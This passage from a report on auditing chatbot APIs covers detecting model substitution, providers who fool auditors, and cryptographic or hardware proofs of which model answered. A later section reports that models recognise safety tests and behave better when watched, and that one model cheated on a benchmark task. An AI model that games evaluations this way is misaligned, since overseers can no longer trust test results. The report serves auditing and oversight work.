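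The test also detected further training more than half the time, even when the researchers trained a model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. Further training on one subject can therefore detectably change answers about another, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what the provider changed.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. To avoid flagging companies for an ordinary choice of precision, they counted a failure only if the answers differed from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the model. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of its Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

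The test can't distinguish cost-cutting from a bug or a deliberate change to the model's behavior. The distance doesn't measure harm either. On a coding task, it explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the endpoints' accuracy differed. For a bias audit, a failed test means that results from the reference model may not apply to the service.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual, and a provider might notice it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends each prompt to the live service only once and does the repeated sampling on a local copy of the model. The auditor needs the model's weights, the service's settings and the probabilities that the local copy assigns to each token.

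For each of 100 prompts from real conversations, the local copy writes 100 answers. The auditor then scores these and the single live answer by how well the reference model predicts their wording. A token's rank is 1 if the model gave it the highest probability of coming next, 2 if it gave it the second highest, and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

If the live service runs the same model, the score of its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 reference scores. Over 100 prompts, about 10 live answers should land in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 land in the top tenth, the service is almost certainly running something else. The Cramér–von Mises test gives a p-value for the departure from an even spread.

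A dishonest provider could send only some queries to a substitute model, or recognize the auditor's queries and answer those with the genuine one. Ordinary prompts sent once each are hard to recognize. Because they are spread over many conversations, even a partial substitution leaves some answers in unlikely positions. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from 0% to 100% and averaged the test's power over all shares. By this measure, a test that never detected substitution below a 10% share and always detected it above that would score 0.9.

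| Hidden change | Rank-based test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking system prompt (6 cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 4-bit quantization (3 models) | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| 8-bit quantization (3 models) | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

The first row is the most relevant to political bias, because a hidden system prompt is an easy way to add it. But the system prompts tested were jailbreaks, meant to override a model's safety training, and they probably changed the style of most answers. An instruction to criticize one politician less would barely change most conversations, so it would be much harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues also did not test a provider who knows the method and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose the substitute.

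Formatting affects the rank-based test less than it affects the string comparison. On Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model, the string comparison signaled a difference in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

### Limits of text-only detection

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to defeat several text-only detection methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Classifiers that can recognize different models by their style were only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit version. Asking a model for its name often failed because a system prompt could tell it to give another one. Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero also failed, because an API's answers never exactly matched those of a local copy running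 on different hardware and software.

The maximum mean discrepancy test also did poorly. With two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, its power fell to about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate, when the provider used an 8-bit version for 20% of answers. With smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues got much better results with essentially the same test, so its power must depend heavily on the model and the setup.

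Not all of these failures matter for a bias audit. If a quantized model's answers are almost indistinguishable from the original's, its average political slant is probably similar. A substitute with a clearly different slant should be easier to detect, although using it for only a small share of answers would still help to hide it. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably exposes a determined provider. Firmer checks need the provider to cooperate, for example by committing to a particular model or sharing random numbers that let an auditor recompute an answer.

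### Closed models

Outsiders have no reference copy of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can only compare the service with its own past, by collecting a baseline at the time of the audit and sending the same prompts again later. The distance and the shuffling work as before. The prompts should be fixed, so that a difference between prompts doesn't look like a change in the model, and secret, so that the provider can't preserve the old behavior for those prompts alone. Questions about current events are a poor choice if the product searches the web, because the answers will change with the news.

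Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running Gao and colleagues' test hourly would cost $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. Their own method reduces this to $0.14. It sends the letter "x", requests one token and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, the method compares their averages and uses a permutation test to judge the difference. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training.

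One study monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of the four providers contacted, none confirmed a change; two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. Some of the suspected changes may therefore reflect new hardware or software rather than a new model. The method also works only where the API reveals probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

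*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only text output. It uses inputs for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. Even at temperature zero, repeated requests then produce sometimes one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually makes one token clearly more likely, and the same token then comes back every time. To find such inputs, the auditor sends many short ones three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The auditor samples these 50 times to set a baseline, then sends five of them three times at each later check.

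In laboratory tests, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative did so 88% of the time and cost $67 a year. The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, a switch from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. In a broader search, about a quarter of the endpoints had no usable inputs.

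With hourly checks, a single alarm is weak evidence. If two tokens are exactly tied, three requests return the same token a quarter of the time by chance. This happens for all five inputs in about one of every 1,000 checks, or about nine times a year. For the live endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. That rule would have missed the 16-hour episode on X, even if they had been monitoring the bot itself.

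*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays, which are resellers that pass users' requests on to a model.

### From a detected change to a finding about bias

An alarm gives the auditor a reason to repeat the bias test, but it isn't evidence of bias, because the provider may have replaced a chip, fixed a bug or even removed a slant. A model that already favored one party when the auditor collected the baseline can keep favoring it without triggering an alarm. At best, stability means the original audit's findings still apply, and any bias that audit missed is still there.

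Stability on the monitored prompts also doesn't guarantee stability on others. Retraining a model, or adding a line to a system prompt that accompanies every message, tends to shift the output probabilities slightly across all prompts, so even a prompt consisting of the letter "x" can reveal the change. But a filter that reacts only to one politician's name leaves all other answers unchanged. If such a filter covers one subject in 200, 25 prompts on randomly chosen subjects have only a 12% chance of triggering it.

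Auditors can reduce this risk by sending a few very sensitive prompts every hour and a larger set, covering every subject in the claim, less often. For the imaginary chatbot audit, the larger set would include all 300 policy disputes, and the auditor would send it through the same web app as before. Auditors who renew a finding should also state the date of the last check, the subjects it covered and the size of change it could reliably have detected.

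## When the provider can prepare for the audit

Regular checks can show that an auditor keeps reaching the same system, but not that users reach it too. A provider that recognizes the auditor's queries could answer them with a compliant system for years and give everyone else a different one. This is called fairwashing, and the earlier sample-size calculations did not account for it.

Researchers have already found mismatches between what platforms gave outsiders and what users saw. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, later revised) cites discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a joint study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm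 by Meta and independent scientists, criticized because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. Neither case proves an attempt to deceive, since a bug or an unrelated update can also cause a mismatch. But providers often have the opportunity to deceive, because regulators usually have to notify a platform before auditing it.

### When the provider controls the only interface

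Suppose a regulator queries a lender's system, through an interface the lender built for the audit, to check whether women's approval rate is at least 80% of men's. The lender knows this rule and sees the queries. If its real system complies, it can answer honestly. If the real system doesn't comply, the lender can usually return a different set of answers that does. Where no set of answers would comply, even a perfectly fair lender would fail, so the test is useless.

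If the auditor can query the model only through an interface the provider controls, compliant answers show only that the interface complies. More queries don't help, because they all go through the same interface.

The two-source paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulates this with census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. The real model made this favorable prediction for women at 0.24 times the rate for men. Changing 32% of the unfavorable answers about women raised the ratio to 0.83, above the 80% threshold. An auditor who saw only the altered answers would have passed the model despite its large bias.

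### Why clever queries don't help

The auditor has a better chance if the provider must answer with its real model during the audit and can replace it only afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analyze this as a game:

1. The provider tells the auditor which family of models it uses, such as decision trees.
2. The auditor queries the model on a set of cases, the audit set, and may choose each case in light of the earlier answers.
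3. The provider may switch to another model in the family, but the new model must give the same answer as the old one on every case in the audit set.

The last rule, the consistency condition, is reasonable because an auditor could expose an inconsistent model by repeating an old query. The provider can still change its answers to all other queries, so the auditor needs to know how much the parity gap could vary among all the models that fit the answers so far.

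For this calculation the gap has a sign: it is the approval rate of group A minus that of group B, and can be anything from −1 to 1. Before the audit, the range of possible gaps is therefore 2. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the family contains a model for every possible assignment of "yes" and "no" to the cases, then after the audit

range = 2 − (share of group A in the audit set + share of group B in the audit set)

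If each group has 1,000 people and the auditor checks 100 from each, the range is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8.

The formula depends on how many people the auditor checked in each group, but not on who they were or what the model answered. A model that can fit any labeling can combine any answers inside the audit set with any answers outside it, so one answer doesn't help the auditor predict the next. The best adaptive strategy therefore gives no more protection than drawing the same number of people from each group at random.

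An auditor who doesn't know the family of models is in the same position, since they can't rule out any combination of answers. Outsiders who test a closed chatbot are usually in this situation. The share of all possible prompts they can audit is also practically zero, so the consistency condition alone barely limits how often the chatbot can refuse requests from each side.

### How far the gap can widen

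Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a provider can always add after an audit of a given size. Their lower bound is

increase in the parity gap ≥ (N − B) / s_max

or zero if B is larger than N. Here

- B is the number of cases that the auditor can check
- s_max is the number of people in the larger group
- N is the number of people whose answers the provider could change to widen the gap, namely those in the favored group whom the model rejected and those in the other group whom it approved.

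Each case in the audit set blocks at most one of these N changes, so at least N − B remain. Dividing the number of remaining changes by the size of the larger group gives a difference in approval rates.

If two groups each have 1,000 people and half of each group is approved, the gap is 0. The provider could favor group A by approving the 500 people it rejected there and rejecting the 500 it approved in group B, so N = 1,000. After an audit of 200 cases, the gap can still rise to at least (1,000 − 200)/1,000 = 0.8.

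The true figure in this example is worse, because the formula counts changes in only one direction. An auditor who uses all 200 checks to block changes that favor group A leaves the provider free to favor group B. The auditor does best by splitting the checks, which limits the gap to 0.9 in either direction. This agrees with Godinot and colleagues' range of 1.8, from −0.9 to 0.9.

The table compares this with the margin of error for an honest provider, whose system stays the same, when the auditor draws half the cases at random from each group.

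| Cases audited, out of 2,000 | Largest gap that a dishonest provider could reach | Margin of error with an honest provider (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.90 | ±0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | ±0.04 |
| 1,900 | 0.05 | ±0.01 |

Checking half the population is more than enough for a fairly precise estimate if the provider is honest, but the auditor has to check 95% to keep the gap within 5 percentage points if the provider is dishonest.

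An auditor who concentrates on the cases most open to manipulation also gets a distorted picture of the current model. Verma and colleagues therefore consider an auditor who must check equal numbers from both groups, with an audit set that reproduces the model's true gap to within a tolerance. In the example, with a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound rises from 0.8 to (1,000 − 100 × 1.05)/1,000, or 0.895, so this audit set gives slightly less protection against the next model, although it measures the current one better.

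### How ordinary models compare

These results describe a worst case. They assume a fixed population, a model with unlimited capacity that can memorize any set of answers, and a provider that knows exactly which cases the auditor checked. The bound also assumes that the provider wants the largest possible gap, which hardly any company would. But this is little comfort to the auditor, because a provider that wants to hide a modest bias needs to change fewer answers.

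The assumption about capacity matters a lot for simple models. Verma and colleagues tested logistic regression, which scores people with one weighted formula, and small neural networks on data about students, borrowers and criminal defendants. For each audit set, they searched for the most biased model that still gave the same answers. The gaps widened much less than the theory allows. For logistic regression on the defendants' data, an audit set of more than about 50 cases left little room for manipulation. It is hard to change a single formula's answer for one person without also changing its answers for similar people. For the same reason, choosing cases near the line between approval and rejection worked better than random selection.

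More flexible models left more room for manipulation. When Godinot and colleagues audited 10% of each dataset, decision trees and models that combine many trees could come close to the maximum range of 2 on two of three datasets. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate version of each kind of model was fairly easy to audit, which helps audits of honest providers. But a provider could switch to the hardest version to audit and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy.

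Neither study tested a language model. A large language model has far more capacity than any of these models and can learn exceptions for particular prompts, so it is probably closer to the worst case than logistic regression is. A chatbot's answers are also partly random, which weakens the consistency condition because a changed answer to a repeated prompt no longer proves a switch.

### Covert and repeated queries

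The theorem gives the provider freedom only on cases that nobody checks again. Suppose the provider in the example passes an audit of 200 people and then widens the gap to 0.9 by approving 95% of one group and 5% of the other. A second audit with 10 new people from each group would almost certainly reveal this, unless the provider recognized the queries in time. Repeated audits with fresh cases are therefore much harder to prepare for than a single certification. A cryptographic commitment can also address the switch by fixing the model so that the provider can't swap it unnoticed.

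Covert queries keep the provider from knowing which cases matter. If it can't tell the auditor from other users, it has to treat both alike, and the ordinary statistics apply again. Partial secrecy can be enough to detect a large bias, though it takes more queries. Suppose a chatbot refuses 34% of requests about one government and 14% of those about another, but the provider recognizes 80% of the auditor's queries and refuses 14% of those for either government. The auditor then sees refusal rates of 18% and 14%. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting this difference takes about 1,300 queries per group instead of 71.

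Queries sent one at a time from ordinary accounts are harder to recognize as an audit than a single batch sent through a special interface. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, analyze the batch as the worst case for the auditor, because the provider can plan all its answers together. The auditor also needs to keep the prompts secret until after the test. Once prompts are public, as Anthropic's paired prompts are, any developer can train a model on them. As a compromise, the auditor can publish each set after use and write a new one for the next audit.

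Keeping the audit secret from the provider doesn't help detect a bias with a rare trigger that the auditor never tries. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can build into a model some behaviors that no efficient test of its outputs can find.

### A private prior

An auditor who must use the provider's interface can still check whether the answers it returns are plausible. The auditor's prior is the set of models they could reasonably expect for the task, given what they already know. The audit tests whether the answers are fair and whether they could come from a model in that set.

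The auditor has to keep the prior private, because a provider who knows it can choose answers that are both fair and plausible. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor would know in advance that no plausible model is fair and wouldn't need an audit.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues build the prior from a private dataset with known correct answers. Changing answers to look fair usually makes some of them wrong, so an unusually high error rate can reveal the manipulation. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 past loans, 500 for each group, and knows who repaid. The lender's real model is wrong about 100 of them. To hide a 15-point gap, the lender changes 75 answers in one group. If all 75 were correct before, the number of errors rises to 175.

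Whether 175 errors are suspicious depends on how many errors honest models make. If none makes more than 120, the auditor has reason to suspect the lender. If some make 200, the auditor can't object to 175 without also accusing honest lenders.

The experiments in the paper had the same problem. The researchers trained models to predict employment from US census data and to recognize features of celebrities in photographs, then looked for the largest gap that a provider could hide without raising the error rate above a threshold based on the best model's accuracy. Providers could hide 10 to 20 percentage points of unfairness, which was often all of it. In the main results, raising the number of audited cases from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the hidden gap for only one task, recognizing whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so honest models have similar error rates and the auditor can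 set a strict threshold.

The method also fails if the auditor's reference answers show no gap between the groups. Making the provider's answers fairer then doesn't move them away from the reference, and the paper proves that the chance of detection falls to zero.

For this reason, a private set of correct answers is of little use in an audit for censorship. A provider that wanted to pass would give the auditor full and accurate answers, which would match the set better than its normal answers do. Tests of political slant have a different problem, since many of their questions have no correct answer.

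### A trusted second source

The more general remedy is to compare answers from the audit interface with trusted evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as records donated by users or answers that the auditor collects through the public product without being recognized. Records from before the provider knew about the audit are especially valuable, because the provider had no reason to tailor them.

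If both sources should contain exactly the same information, one mismatch is enough to flag the provider. For example, a social media platform's API might return the same posts as its website. Usually the sources differ in format or detail, and the auditor has to translate between them. A hiring tool's audit interface may have a field for gender, while the public form accepts only a CV. The auditor then needs a rule, called a consistency proxy, that estimates gender from the first name. The rule is sometimes wrong, so even an honest provider produces some mismatches.

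In the two-source test by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor estimates how many mismatches an honest provider would produce and raises the alarm if the actual number is too high. Their proxy inferred gender from the last letter of French first names and was 94.2% accurate. An honest provider should therefore produce about 7 mismatches in 127 cross-checks (127 × 5.8%). The auditor raises the alarm above 12 mismatches, a threshold that allows for chance and keeps the risk of a false accusation to at most 5%.

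The researchers applied this test to the simulated provider that changed 32% of its unfavorable answers about women. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the test had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. When the provider chose which answers to alter in other ways, the chance ranged from 37% to 80%. The paper's formula gives nearly 100% if 32% of all cross-checked answers are false, but the provider altered only some answers about women. The reported 70% is therefore a safer figure for planning. About 340 cross-checks raised the detection rate to 100% in the simulation, but left fewer queries for measuring fairness.

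The test assesses fairness and honesty separately. A provider can fail on honesty even if its real system is fair, for instance because it gave the auditor a different version that it considered safer. Regulators may want different penalties for discriminating and for misleading an auditor.

The provider must not supply the data that the auditor uses to calibrate the proxy. Suppose 25 of the 127 cross-checks fail to match. If the auditor knows from a census that the proxy is 94.2% accurate, 25 is far above the limit of 12. But if the provider has persuaded the auditor that the proxy is only 80% accurate, 25 is about the number of mismatches expected from an honest provider. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider with this influence can always hide the manipulation, however many cross-checks the auditor makes. They recommend calibrating the proxy with censuses, surveys or other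 outside sources, and compare this rule to the requirement that financial auditors be independent.

This rule is hard to apply to chatbots. Answers vary from run to run, and even an honest provider's API and product differ in ordinary ways, so the auditor needs to know how many mismatches to expect between the two. No public source has this figure, and usually only the provider has the data to estimate it. A comparison can still show that the audit interface gives more balanced answers than the product, but it may not show whether the provider meant to mislead anyone. If the claim is about what users get, the auditor can avoid much of the problem by basing the finding on the product.

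The test also assumes that the provider doesn't recognize the auditor in the second source. Donated records make this assumption more credible than test accounts do. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that the law should guarantee auditors access to the interfaces that the public uses, as well as to special audit APIs.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently without any help from the provider. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models, the usual subjects of censorship audits, had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Pre-release tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also indicate that several of the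 properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026).

Whether a model recognizes a test matters for an audit only if recognizing it changes the model's answers. Anthropic looked for this effect in the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of its behavior. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found evidence that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse. Outside auditors can't make this kind of measurement because they don't see the internal states.

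Telling a model that it is being tested has had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

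In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that telling a model about an evaluation made no significant difference to its behavior unless they also said what it measured. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This may partly explain the effect on Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned that the benchmark measured behavior. All six models in the study also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

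None of these experiments measured political bias or censorship. But the purpose of a paired-prompt test is easy to guess, especially if the prompts are short, symmetrical and about well-known disputes. If a model identifies the prompts as a neutrality test and gives more balanced answers than usual, the audit will underestimate the slant users see. Comparing the two answers in a pair doesn't correct for this, because the model may recognize both prompts as part of a test. Sending secret prompts from ordinary accounts doesn't solve the problem either if their wording still looks like a test.

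Auditors can reduce the risk by basing prompts on real conversations that users have donated, with the typing errors and irrelevant details left in. They can also adapt Hsu and Arnesen's experiment by sending the same paired prompts with and without a sentence explaining that the test measures political neutrality. If the sentence makes the answers more balanced, the model can reduce its slant during a test, so scores from prompts that look like tests are probably too favorable. If the answers stay the same, the model may be unaffected by tests, or it may have recognized the test without the sentence.

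## Proving which model produced an answer

An auditor who relies on outputs has to guess whether users reach the same system the auditor tested. Cryptography can remove some of this guesswork. The provider publishes a short value that commits it to a specific model, and each answer comes with evidence that this model produced it.

### Commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A provider that publishes the hash of its weights commits to them, because it can't later pass off other weights as the originals. If it adds a long random number to the file before hashing, outsiders also can't test guesses about the file's contents.

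Proof systems often commit to a model's weights with a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing the weights in blocks and then hashing the results in pairs until a single value remains. With a million blocks, about 20 hashes are enough to show that one block belongs to the committed model, so a checker doesn't need the other blocks.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a model but doesn't show that the provider uses it. The provider has to prove this without disclosing the weights, so it needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

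Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that two balls have different colors. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben is practically certain that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which color.

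Random checks also work for language models, whose computation consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes only 75 million. In the arithmetic that proof systems use, with about two billion possible values for each number in r, a wrong C passes this test at most about once in two billion tries.

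In this simple version, the checker sees the matrices. A zero-knowledge system instead uses commitments to the matrices and masks whatever it reveals with random numbers. The prover derives each random challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't choose convenient challenges, and anyone can check the finished proof later. A proof of inference combines many such checks to show that the committed model produced a given output from a given input.

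### From the audit to the user

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes that providers commit to a model and then prove that it produced each response. An audit could use this as follows:

1. The provider publishes its commitment.
2. The auditor writes new prompts, sends them and checks the proof that comes with each answer.
3. The auditor publishes the findings together with the commitment.
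4. Every later answer carries a proof, which the user's software checks against the same commitment.

The order matters, because a provider that knows the prompts before it commits can train the model on them.

The provider now cannot swap the model after the audit or give some users a cheaper or more slanted one, because the users' software would reject the answers. Suppose the dishonest provider in the earlier example commits to a model before the auditor draws 200 of the 2,000 cases at random, and proves that this model made every decision. It can no longer widen the gap after the audit, so the honest provider's margin of error applies again. Auditors also don't need statistical tests to check whether the model has changed, because a new model needs a new commitment. But a committed model can still detect tests or have a bias with a rare trigger.

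All of this fails if the provider shows different people different commitments. It could give the auditor the commitment to a balanced model and give users in one country the commitment to a slanted one. Every proof would be valid, and nobody would notice unless the two groups compared commitments. The provider should therefore record its commitments in a public log that lets it add entries but not remove them. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. Outside observers compare their copies of the log so that the provider can't maintain two versions.

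A log can also record updates. If a provider lists one model for free accounts and another for subscribers, each user can see whether the auditor tested theirs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary, describes proving which model version is running as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

### Proving times in 2026

Until recently, proofs were far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge systems were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Two other papers measured proof times on smaller models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed the DeepProve system on versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on Llama 2.

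Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare built FlashProve, which hides the weights. Solberg (2026) describes Sable, which does not hide them.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters) | 16 | 526 seconds on a CPU |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 (7 billion) | not given | 388 seconds |
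| Sable | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 24 requests of 1,024 | about 225 seconds on one GPU |

FlashProve benefits from Maverick's design, which uses only about 17 billion of the model's parameters for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A proof is about 19 MB and takes a computer about 17 seconds to check. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

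Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving a billion answers of that length each day would cost $64 million, even for a model much smaller than the leading ones.

A provider could reduce the computation needed by proving only a sample of its answers. It would publish a hash of each answer as it sends it, and the auditor would pick answers at random for the provider to prove. If 1% of answers came from another model, 300 random picks would expose this with 95% probability. At 72 times the normal computation per proof, proving one answer in a thousand adds about 7%. Users would have to check that the hashes of their answers were published, because the provider could otherwise leave out answers it doesn't want to prove. Sampling would also miss a substitution that affects only a handful of people.

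Current "proofs of inference" also cover less than their name suggests. Solberg notes that FlashProve by default proves only a single token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. It doesn't check random word choices, and it accepts an answer that the provider has cut short. A provider could therefore drop an inconvenient last paragraph and still produce a valid proof. Sable covers every token and the rule for when an answer ends, but about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

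Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary inference rounds differently on different machines. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. A provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor has to test that version too.

FlashProve-Next, an independent researcher's project, tries to avoid this by checking random pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, acknowledges that the default thresholds let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer. Song chose these thresholds to catch providers who save money with a cheaper model. They are much too loose for a bias audit, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning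 of a sentence. Lowering the thresholds to 10% means proofs take about 6.6 times the resources, and a provider could still replace one word.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a chip that runs software without letting the machine's owner look inside. The chip hashes the software when it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user's device checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the published software, and only then sends an encrypted prompt. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Andrew Miller, 2026) explains that public logs can store these signed hashes so that auditors can later check what ran on a given day.

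Enclaves add little to the cost of running a model and are already in use, mostly to protect users' privacy. Anthropic has published a design for using them with Claude, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. For an audit, the signed software must also check the hash of the weights it loads, because otherwise the signature identifies only the program, not the model.

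The main weakness of secure enclaves is that users must trust the chip maker's keys and design, and trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing, power use or memory traffic. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's declared protections for the H100, a common AI chip, exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more in an audit than in most uses because the provider under suspicion may own the machines. The risk is lower if the provider rents them from an unrelated cloud company.

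Bugs in the approved software are another problem, since the chip will sign a program whether or not it is faulty. Enclaves also don't protect a prompt before it reaches them. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The gateway OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. The disconnection alone doesn't show that the hardware failed.

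### Recomputing answers with shared randomness

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can also rerun some prompts on it and compare the answers. Exact comparison rarely works, because tiny rounding differences can change one word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its most likely token.

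DiFR ("divergence from reference") deals with both the rounding and the deliberate randomness in word choice. Many systems choose a word by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the auditor generate the noise from the same seed (a starting number), they should nearly always choose the same word. Suppose a model scores "protest" 5.0 and "riot" 4.6, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.8. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the answer should contain "riot". If it contains "protest", that word's total is 0.3 short of the highest. Rounding can explain an occasional small shortfall but not a high average over many words.

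Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a subtler compression of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the auditor had to allow for different hardware. The experiments did not include hidden political instructions.

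The recomputation takes fewer resources than writing the answer did, because the auditor already has the text and can process all its tokens in parallel. A variant that compares compressed internal activations needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations similarly. But the variant has a serious gap for a bias audit, because the provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and submit the resulting activations.

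The auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song objects that users of closed models never have these. A provider could give them to an auditor in a secure room, but the public would then have to trust that auditor.

| Method | What users must trust | Extra cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | Mathematical assumptions and the checking software | About 40 to 95 times normal computing for each proved answer | Tested up to 400 billion parameters |
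| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the physical security of the machines and the approved software | Usually small | Whatever fits on supported chips |
| Recomputation (DiFR) | Whoever recomputes the answers | Less than one extra run for each checked answer | Tested up to 30 billion parameters; larger models are possible if the auditor can run them |

Enclaves are the practical choice today for a public claim about a closed model. Recomputation is better for open models because anyone can do it. Proofs require the least trust in people or companies, but at current prices they suit samples and disputed answers better than everyday use.

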